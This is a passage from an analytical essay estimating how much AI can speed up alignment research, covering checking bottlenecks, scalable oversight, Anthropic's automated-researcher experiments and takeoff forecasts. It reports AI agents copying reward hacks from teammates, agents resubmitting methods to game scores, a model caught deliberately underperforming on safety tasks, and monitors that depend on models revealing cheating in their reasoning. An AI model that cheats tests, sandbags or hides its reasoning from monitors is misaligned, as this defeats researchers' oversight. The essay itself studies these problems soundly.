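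Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes every test. After the same ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is 9%, about 90 times as high as if the theory were certain to be right. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would still leave it at 9%. Testing the theory itself, or using a method that doesn't depend on it, would help much more.

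Any estimate that adds up researcher-years can overstate progress when papers share an assumption. Ten such papers can take as much work as ten independent ones but provide much weaker evidence. AI copies make this worse because they can produce a hundred papers on one assumption before anyone questions it.

Forecasters and safety engineers also have to combine evidence from sources that are not independent. One of their methods is to map which evidence depends on which assumptions. This should work for obvious connections, such as two papers that use the same technique for looking inside a model, but it helps less with assumptions nobody has noticed.

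### Trying the product and seeing what happens

In most sciences, later work eventually exposes earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carried light, until experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon the idea. A field can make progress despite decades of poor judgment if new evidence keeps correcting its mistakes.

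Griffin (2026) argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that capabilities research can use this kind of correction much more safely than alignment research can. Direct feedback is often dangerous, and the safer alternatives are often indirect. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but might kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but might be misleading.

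In capabilities research, more direct feedback carries more risk, but the risk rises gradually. A company that wants an AI to make money can first let it trade with pretend money, then with real money, and finally let it run a business. If the business fails, the company can learn from the result and try again. Vague research questions also get feedback. It is hard to tell in advance whether a research idea is good, but a good one should eventually raise benchmark scores.

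Because alignment researchers can't build a misaligned superintelligence, watch it cause a catastrophe and then fix it, they have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether human experts approve of the research. An AI that learns to win their approval may produce work that merely looks good. Griffin argues only that getting feedback on capabilities is not the source of the danger, though capabilities research may well produce a dangerous system.

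How much this matters depends on how much researchers can learn about superhuman models from today's models. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, experience with one is fairly direct evidence about the next. A commenter on Griffin's essay thinks AI progress has been fast but continuous in this way. This argument is good for failures that gradually become more common as models improve, but weaker for failures that appear suddenly, such as when a model first becomes able to manipulate its own training. If AI progress speeds up a lot, developers will also have less time to learn from each model before the next one arrives.

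### Lowering the checking share with AI

The checking share need not stay fixed. If AI makes human checking *c* times as fast, the formula becomes:

**speedup = 1 / (h / c + (1 − h) / m)**

The ceiling rises from 1/*h* to *c*/*h*. The table shows the effect for work that starts with a checking share of 20%.

| Speedup of checking | m = 3 | m = 10 | m = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
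| 2x | 2.7 | 5.6 | 9.3 | 10 |
| 4x | 3.2 | 7.7 | 17 | 20 |
| 10x | 3.5 | 10 | 36 | 50 |

Faster checking matters most when AI is already very good at everything else. Making checking ten times as fast raises the overall speedup from 2.1x to 3.5x at a labor multiplier of 3, and from 4.8x to 36x at a multiplier of 100.

One reason to expect faster checking is that finding an answer is often harder than recognizing a good one. Nie and colleagues found a similar gap within the checking of mathematical proofs. An AI looking for errors has to search the whole proof, but an AI given a suspected error only has to decide whether it is real and serious. On research-level problems, the AI scored 0.68 at telling good from bad when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging single suspected errors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

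In one system, one AI proposes errors and another judges them. Compared with taking a vote among AI judges, this cut the number of invalid solutions that people had to review by 46%, or by 57% after extra training. If reviewers spend nearly all their time on invalid solutions, checking that took 20% of the original work time would take about 11% or 9% of it. With a labor multiplier of 10, the speedup would then rise from 3.6x to 5.3x or 6.0x.

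The filter also increases review capacity. On the research-level problems, the version without extra training rejected 58% of invalid solutions while losing at most 5% of valid ones. If one result in ten is valid, reviewers would check about five results per valid one instead of ten, and the 100 reviewers would find about 190 researcher-years of valid work a year instead of 94.

With stronger models, the system found real mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics papers that the researchers gave it, although the papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections. It also found a mistake in an early version of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed the mistake. AI can clearly help a lot with checking mathematics, but the 12 failed rounds suggest that repeating the same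 kind of review may not help much.

Alignment lacks some of what makes this possible in mathematics. To limit how much valid work the filter discards, someone has to test it on solutions known to be valid, but conceptual alignment research has few results that experts agree on. Many safety claims are also claims that something is absent, for example that a list of threats is complete or that a model has no hidden goal. A reviewer can confirm a gap once someone points it out, but that doesn't show there are no others.

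### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight methods are meant to make difficult work easier for people to judge. In one method, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human decides which is right. In another, people and AIs break a question into smaller ones that are easier to answer. Developers can also train an AI to imitate careful human judgments, then use it where people have no time to judge the work themselves. If these methods work, people spend less time on each result, which lowers the checking share.

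It is unclear how much splitting up tasks and listening to AIs debate can help people evaluate research. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even with both methods. Alignment experts might be in a similar position with superhuman alignment research. But the first goal is only to evaluate research as good as that of top human experts, which should be much easier.

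Bowkis and colleagues raise the more specific problem that existing methods don't offer a good way to combine the judgments that remain after a safety assessment is broken into parts. These judgments, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a large one, are probabilities that depend on one another. The problem is much smaller for a mathematical proof, where each step is either right or wrong.

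One proposal for further research is to have an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people have far less to read. A second AI would then try to predict the conclusions of the original research from those studies alone, and the studies would score higher the more accurate its predictions were. But the new studies could repeat a mistake in the original research and still score highly.

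Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production. Simpler forms of AI review are already in use. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer checks every proposed code change. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chat service. This is useful because human engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed the other two-thirds.

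The AAAI-26 conference tried AI review on a larger scale. Its system reviewed all 22,977 main-track papers in less than a day, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy. The speed is good evidence that AI can read far more than people can, but the survey is weaker evidence that the reviews were right, because it relies on the kind of human approval that Bowkis and colleagues distrust.

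### When faster checking lets more errors through

Faster checking raises the speedup in the formula even if it misses more errors. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because both may miss the same errors. Adding a human doesn't always fix this. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

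An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how misplaced trust can lose more time than it saves. An AI reviewed drafts in which the true error rate was 30%. It looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews when told that the rate was 3%, but looked something up in every review when told the truth. Misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but let through errors that lost an average of 135 minutes. The AI was able to find the errors, since it corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. The time lost to each error was an assumption in the instructions, and the experiment used only one model.

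People could replace full review with random audits once AI has a good enough record. *Counting the Bandages* recommends about 3/*q* audits with no errors before anyone stops reviewing a type of task, where *q* is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If *q* is 1%, that means 300 audits, which at 4 hours each would take 1,200 hours, or two-thirds of one reviewer's year. If *q* is 0.1%, the audits would take almost seven reviewer-years.

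That is a modest amount of work to remove most of the human checking from a large research program. It works for tasks that AI does many times and that auditors can judge correctly. An auditor who can't recognize a flawed safety argument could pass 300 in a row without learning anything about the error rate.

### Turning judgment into measurement

Researchers can also lower the checking share by making more alignment problems measurable. Mathematics is the clearest model. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao wants new infrastructure for AI-generated mathematics, such as large challenges in which formal proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof, verify the solutions. A person then doesn't have to read a thousand-page proof to trust it, but still has to check that the theorem is stated as intended.

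Few alignment questions are that precise, but researchers can design tests for some of them. Carlsmith suggests testing scalable oversight on questions whose answers the researchers know and the participants don't. For example, physicists who don't specialize in string theory could use AI to evaluate recent results in that field. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find them. Automated researchers could run many of these experiments, so progress on empirical alignment research could make conceptual work easier to check.

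A good measure lets researchers apply the same human judgment to many results. If they spend 2 researcher-years making sure that a test measures the right thing, and then use it to score 200 researcher-years of AI work, the checking share is only about 1%. But if the test measures the wrong thing, all 200 researcher-years of work may be misdirected. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this especially once AIs start inventing the measures as well as optimizing for them.

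Measurement therefore helps most where researchers can compare a test's results with the behavior it is meant to predict. They can check whether a test for cheating on coding tasks predicts cheating in everyday use, but not whether a test predicts what a superhuman AI would do if it could take over.

### Comparison with human research

Another reply is that human researchers also make mistakes, share assumptions and approve work they haven't read carefully, and yet science advances. Someone who believes that human researchers could eventually solve alignment must also believe that they would recognize a solution.

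AI research should be compared with human research rather than with a perfect standard, because a researcher-year already includes human errors. Only the *extra* errors in AI research should reduce its value in researcher-years. Suppose a wrong result does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. If 5% of accepted human results are wrong, the average human result is worth 0.5 of a correct one. If 6% of accepted AI results are wrong, the average AI result is worth 0.4 of a correct one, or 80% as much as the average human result. If 10% are wrong, the average AI result is worth nothing. When errors do this much harm, a small difference in error rates can matter more than a large difference in speed.

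People also know more about their colleagues than about AI. A reviewer usually has good reason to think a human researcher is honestly trying to find the right answer, so the reviewer looks for ordinary mistakes rather than work designed to win approval. Carlsmith calls this kind of evidence "process-focused" because it concerns how someone produced the work. Developers could gather similar evidence about AI by studying its behavior or looking for signs of deception inside the model. They could also train it on easy problems and test it on harder ones they can still check. If it did well, they would have some reason to trust it on problems slightly too hard for them to check.

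Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can confirm the trust is justified on those last problems without a way to check them. The comparison with human research is most convincing for AI that does familiar kinds of experiments in amounts people can read, and least convincing for a safety assessment that combines thousands of AI-written studies. No human research team has produced anything like that assessment, so there is no record of how often people would get it right.

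## What experiments with automated alignment researchers measured

The alignment multipliers so far have been guesses or figures borrowed from capabilities research. In 2026 Anthropic ran two experiments that come closer to measuring one. In each, AI agents and human researchers worked on the same alignment problem and got scores on the same scale.

### Weak models teaching strong ones

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the first experiment, which was about weak-to-strong supervision. In this setup, a weak model trains a stronger one by showing it answers that the weak model considers good. The weak model stands in for humans, and the strong model for a future AI whose work humans can't fully check. Researchers want training methods that help the strong model do better than its teacher instead of copying its mistakes.

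The score is the fraction of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance that a method closes. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the strong model could get 80%, and the method brings it to 70%, the score is 0.5.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each could run experiments, submit methods for scoring and share results with the others on a forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours. Running the agents and training the models cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

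Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its later experiment, their time would cost $16,800. For about the same money, the agents scored four times as high. This doesn't show a fourfold speedup, because nobody knows how long the two researchers would have needed to reach 0.97, or whether they would have reached it at all.

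The agents developed their methods on chat tasks, and the methods only partly carried over to new problems. The best one scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second best scored 0.75 on math but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement, so the 800 agent-hours contributed roughly nothing to improving that model. Anthropic tested only one idea there, with a simple way of scoring it, so better methods might have worked. It also warns that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

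The experiment also gives some evidence on the parallel discount. Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without those hints, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and reached a little less than three times the human score.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen and colleagues ran a larger experiment on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Three to five benchmarks measured each failure.

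For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a leaderboard of what had worked so far and a literature survey that other agents had prepared. It then chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. A monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single H200 data center chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent started again. A typical search produced about 150 scored methods.

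The score for each benchmark was again the share of a gap:

**share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)**

A model that goes from 60% to 90% closes three-quarters of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark does not improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

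For the human side of the comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and got up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented and scored them, but the researchers could not see a score and revise.

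According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap, depending on the failure. On deception, they closed an average of 85% over several runs, while six human ideas averaged 20%. This comparison favors the agents because it sets the best of about 150 methods against an average human idea. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human idea, which therefore closed somewhere between 62% and 71% of the gap, depending on how Anthropic calculated the 20%.

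The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures. On three of them, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. Scoring by geometric mean disadvantages people who can't test their ideas, because an idea that greatly improves two benchmarks but leaves a third unchanged scores zero. Its author would have seen the problem after a single trial run.

Human ideas didn't help as starting points either. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human idea and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Human direction seems to add little on tasks like these, which fits the additive picture of AI help. But both groups read the same survey of earlier research, most of it presumably by humans.

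### How far the August methods carried over

The August methods transferred better than the April ones. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents conversations meant to provoke bad behavior. The agents needed several benchmarks, because methods they developed against only one did not generalize.

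The check on general abilities was fairly weak because it reliably caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and every one of those methods passed the check. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. Some of the methods that improved safety probably also made the models less useful.

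The small models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, so Chen and colleagues also tried a much larger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

The August result is impressive, but it doesn't overturn the failure on Sonnet 4. In April, Anthropic applied a method from small models to a production model. In August, the agent searched directly on the large model, so its method didn't have to transfer from smaller ones. The search also optimized against the same audit that supplied the final score, while the released model's training had to cover far more than these ten failures.

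Anthropic describes the winning solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That figure refers to the amount of training data, so it can't be used as an alignment multiplier.

### Deriving a multiplier

The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. Five agents worked at once, so this took 32 agent-hours. The 30 human ideas average about 4.3 per failure, which represents up to 34 hours of human work per failure. An agent cost about $4 an hour in fees for running Claude alone, and a human cost $150 an hour. The April figure of $22 per agent-hour is a rough estimate of the cost with training included.

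| Comparison | Humans | Agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea, hours on the clock | 8 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| All ideas for one failure, hours on the clock | 34 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| All ideas for one failure, hours worked | 34 | 32 | 1.1 |
| Cost, without model training | $5,100 | $128 | 40 |
| Cost, at April's $22 per agent-hour | $5,100 | $704 | 7 |

The same experiment therefore gives ratios from about 1 to 40. On the four failures where a human idea scored above zero, the agents needed 8.6 hours instead of 6.4, which lowers all the ratios by about a quarter.

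For the copy route, hours worked are the right comparison. An agent-hour replaced about one researcher-hour, and since agents can work 24 hours a day, each agent replaced about three researchers. This estimate makes the agents look slower than they were, because their hours include implementing and testing the ideas and the human hours don't. But the agents could also see their scores and improve, which makes them look better than they would have against humans who could do the same.

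The headcount route instead requires the number of human hours left after AI does its part. In this experiment, almost none were left during the search, because benchmarks replaced human judgment. Before the search, people chose the benchmarks and checked about 25 questions and 25 model responses for each by hand. The comparison leaves out the hours they spent on this.

If no benchmark existed, a person would have to judge every method. Assuming the agents spread their 150 methods evenly over 48 hours, they tried about 20 before passing the best human idea. Judging those 20 at half an hour each would take 10 human hours, compared with 34 without the agents, for a labor multiplier of 3.4. At two hours each, judging would take 40 hours, which is more than the researchers needed without the agents. So none of these ratios applies to alignment problems that lack a good score.

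Even for failures that people can measure, the ratio depends on short experiments. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each test took three days instead of half an hour, five agents would need 90 days to try 150 methods. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities.

### Tasks that are hard to score

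METR has compared work that a computer can score with work that needs judgment. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

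Models did much worse on work that needed judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer to conceptual alignment research than anything the agents did in Anthropic's experiments, where people designed the evaluation before the agents started.

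It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but progress on the two kinds of task can't be measured in the same unit. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year, and nobody knows what a tenfold improvement in judging philosophy would look like. The count of useful evaluations can't show a trend either, because it would have stayed at zero even if models had gone from hopeless to nearly useful.

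The limited indirect evidence suggests that the gap has grown. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will eventually narrow the gap by helping people train AI to judge vaguer work. Its failure to improve Sonnet 4 suggests this is still some way off.

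The time horizons are also a weaker guide to everyday research than they seem. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time hardly changed, but that a plausible error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The discrepancy is larger when forecasters apply such numbers to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the companies count success, but real tasks also tend to have less precise goals than test tasks.

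Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Engineers can usually test inference code, so ease of checking doesn't fully explain which tasks AI does well. The capabilities multiplier is therefore also an average over tasks that AI does well and tasks it does badly.

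### Cheating that spreads between agents

Both of Anthropic's experiments relied on agents sharing their work. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in one test on sycophancy, the agents closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%. However, agents that share their work can also learn from each other how to cheat.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

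When working alone, 7% of agents based on one OpenAI model cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code that showed whether each submission was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in that record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An error rate measured on single agents can therefore be far too low for a team. If five agents share a record and each has a 7% chance of cheating at first, there is a 30% chance that at least one cheats. If the automatic check accepts the cheat and the others respond as Vaid's agents did, the average cheating rate in the next round is about 31%. If a right result is worth 1 and a wrong one −9, the average value of an accepted result falls from 0.3 to −2.1.

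Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Agents can learn how to pass the test from a cheat in the record, even if it is labeled "rejected". Removing rejected work from the record would probably be safer.

Warnings worked better. In one experiment, a message from an honest agent about the faulty test cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second message cut it to 2. Warnings worked much less well after a cheat had been accepted into the record, when 82% of warned agents cheated.

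Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbors, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated. In a different experiment, agents continued to a new problem in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Handing the work to a fresh agent with written notes reduced that rate from 70% to 39%.

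Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This does not show that Claude models in general are immune. In another study Vaid cites, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats much more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Vaid's tasks were also all programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

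In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. A monitor had to approve the code before it ran, and every attempt started in a fresh session, which should limit the spread of cheating. Without these safeguards, the rate could be much higher than 2.4%. Anthropic thinks its monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but later models may not.

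### The missing comparison

No published survey or trial has measured how much AI speeds up safety researchers, and no study has used the same method to measure the alignment and capabilities multipliers. Companies do track AI's effect on their researchers in general. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but cautioned that overall progress would probably speed up less.

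*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes a large benchmark of safety research tasks, each with a numeric score to improve, so that companies compete to build the best AI safety researcher. The benchmark doesn't exist yet, and existing ones cover only parts of the field, such as auditing models for misalignment. Such a benchmark would help a little by showing which tasks researchers can hand over to which model. It wouldn't give a labor multiplier, because it leaves out the people who choose the tasks and check the results.

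It might also reveal models that hold back. frmsaul points out that OpenAI caught its GPT-6 Astra model deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks.

The cheapest way to compare alignment and capabilities research directly would be to repeat the August experiment with a capabilities goal, such as making a small model better at math. Five agents for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, and 30 human ideas cost up to $36,000. This time, the human researchers should see their scores and be able to try again. But the experiment would compare the two fields only where they are most alike, so equal multipliers would be weak evidence about the rest of alignment.

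In a fuller trial, researchers on safety and capabilities teams would each list tasks of about a day from their own plans and sort them by how hard the results are to judge. For each task, a coin toss would decide whether the researcher could use the newest model or only an older one. The comparison would be with an older model because few people will now agree to work without AI. The trial would count all the human hours needed for the result to meet a fixed standard, including time spent checking and redoing the AI's work but not time spent waiting for compute. Experts would apply the standard without knowing which model the researcher had used, then recheck the results some months later to see which had turned out to be wrong.

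This design measures only the gain over the older model. If the new model made capabilities researchers twice as fast and alignment researchers 1.5 times as fast, the gap between the fields would have grown by a third, but its full size would still be unknown. Measuring the full gap would require researchers to do some tasks without any AI, perhaps short ones so that they would mind less.

The trial wouldn't have to be very large. If a task one standard deviation harder than average takes twice as long as a typical one, around 130 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting that alignment researchers gain only half as much as capabilities researchers. At one day per task, that is a little over half a researcher-year. Detecting a 20% shortfall would take about 1,200 tasks, or five researcher-years. Both are small compared with the 560 unaided researcher-years of Olson's safety staff.

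Conceptual tasks would be the hardest to include in the trial. METR's staff could judge whether an AI-designed evaluation was useful, so experts can grade some of this work. But if the task were to write a safety argument about a far more capable model, graders might disagree too much for the results to show whether AI had helped.

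## Adding up the labor over the whole window

A labor multiplier describes AI at one moment, but AI keeps improving during the window. A total for the whole window therefore needs a multiplier for every month:

**researcher-years = human alignment researchers × the sum, over all months, of (that month's multiplier / 12)**

Suppose 1,000 alignment researchers work for 18 months while the labor multiplier grows by the same percentage each month, from 2 to 30. Using the starting multiplier for the whole period gives 3,000 researcher-years, and using the final one gives 45,000. The average of the two multipliers, 16, gives 24,000, which is still too high because the multiplier is well below 16 for most of the window. Adding up the labor month by month gives about 15,500.

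### How takeoff models handle a rising multiplier

Takeoff models solve the same problem in reverse, starting from an amount of progress and working out how long it takes. Kokotajlo and Lifland did this in their forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. They first estimated the human-only time between two milestones, which is how long the leading company would need without AI's help or more computing hardware. They then estimated the progress multiplier at each milestone and simulated it rising gradually from one value to the next.

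Going from a superhuman coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher, for example, would take people about 4 years, while the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. Dividing 4 years by 5 gives 9.6 months, and dividing by 25 gives 1.9 months. If each bit of progress raises the multiplier by the same percentage, the answer lies in between:

**calendar time = human-only time × (1 / first multiplier − 1 / last multiplier) / ln(last multiplier / first multiplier)**

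Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this formula to the median estimates. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than the best human researchers, and superintelligence is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

| Step | Human-only time | Progress multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
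| Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

The three steps add up to about 10 months. The published medians are 13 months apart, from March 2027 to April 2028. This gap is longer mainly because the simulation also includes very long possibilities. For example, the 80% interval for the 95-year estimate runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

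The 4-year figure is also a judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a Superhuman AI Researcher, and a 30% chance that the gap between the two would be a scientific problem rather than an engineering one. Four forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that the first step would take a little over six months, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's result was about four months.

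The human-only years in the table measure capabilities progress, not researcher-years. A progress multiplier of 5 corresponds to a labor multiplier of 25 if labor and experiment compute count equally.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced this method. It simulates the inputs to research and calculates how fast AI improves at each point, instead of using human-only times. In the first stage, AI takes over coding. In the second, it catches up with the best humans in research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI does all the research, and progress speeds up further if research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Someone converting months into labor could take a multiplier from the simulation for each month.

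Small modeling choices can substantially change the length of the window. Until August 2026, software improvements took effect in the model before a new AI had been trained using them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added the training runs, which made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case real research has bottlenecks that the model lacks.

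### How long the window might be

Takeoff models give the time between milestones, but none is defined as the point where AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe. Anyone who uses these durations has to decide which milestone ends the window. Ending it at superintelligence probably makes the window too long, because a less capable AI could already be dangerous.

For the AI Futures Model, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. The model alone gave 26% and 43%. Lifland raised these probabilities partly because AI might also speed up chip design and production, and partly because a company with a huge amount of AI labor could switch to research that needs less compute.

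In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview that predates METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland put the median for the same interval at two years, with an 80th percentile of about ten. The median time from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI was 1.25 years, yet Lifland's median dates for those two milestones were about three years apart. Both figures can be right, because when distributions have long tails, the median time between two milestones can differ from the time between their median dates.

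Subtracting the median dates of two milestones can greatly overstate the median time between them. Suppose, for example, that the Automated Coder is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years to arrive, and the next milestone is equally likely to take another 1, 2 or 9. Both medians are 2 years, but the median of their total is 10, so subtracting the median dates would give a window of 8 years instead of 2. With Lifland's figures, the same mistake would more than double the window.

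*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), from the research organization Forethought, presents a model that starts later, when AI has fully automated AI research. The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time. Software had recently been doubling about every three months. Davidson and Houlden guess that full automation would make doublings 8 times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32, so the first would take about 11 days. Under their median assumptions, the second takes about 3% less time than the first. Later doublings slow down again as software approaches its limits.

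Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 40% chance that it would fit into four months. If AI became dangerous after the equivalent of three more years of progress at the old pace, these would be the chances that the window after full automation lasts at most a year or at most four months. The model holds compute constant, so the real window could be shorter. In their model, the chance of a takeoff faster than *AI 2027*'s median is roughly 20%. Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is moderately more likely than he did then, because of METR's findings.

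The newest forecasts have the milestones arriving even earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Their methods gave dates for it from February 2027 to mid-2028. They put the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They say the current speed of progress surprised them. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of reaching that speed by November below 4%.

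| Forecast | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | Median about 1 year; 80% interval from 3 months to over 70 years |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | Three years' worth of progress after full automation | About 40% chance of 4 months or less, 60% of 1 year or less |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 (Lifland's view) | Automated Coder to superintelligence | 30% chance of under 1 year, 60% of under 3 years |
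| AXRP (Lifland's view) | Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Median 1.25 years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | November 2026 to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% chance of under 14 months |

If research is hard to check, that could lengthen the window as well as lower the multiplier. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, changed the AI Futures Project's model so that AI gets better only slowly at judging whether experimental results reflect real value. Top-Expert-Dominating AI then arrives in February 2029, about 27 months after November 2026. When this judgment improves as fast as other research taste, it arrives in June 2027, after about 7 months.

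### A worked example

An 18-month window is within the range of these forecasts, though longer than many of the recent ones. The example above assumes 1,000 human alignment researchers, the top of the plausible range. Without AI, they would do 1,500 researcher-years of work in 18 months. Their labor multiplier rises by about 16% a month, so it doubles every 4.6 months.

In the middle of the first month the multiplier is 2.16, so the researchers do 1,000 × 2.16 / 12 = 180 researcher-years of work that month. In the middle of the last month it is 27.8, and they do 2,320. For a steady percentage rise, there is a shortcut for adding up all 18 months:

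**researcher-years = researchers × years × (last multiplier − first multiplier) / ln(last multiplier / first multiplier)**

This gives 1,000 × 1.5 × 28 / 2.708 ≈ 15,500.

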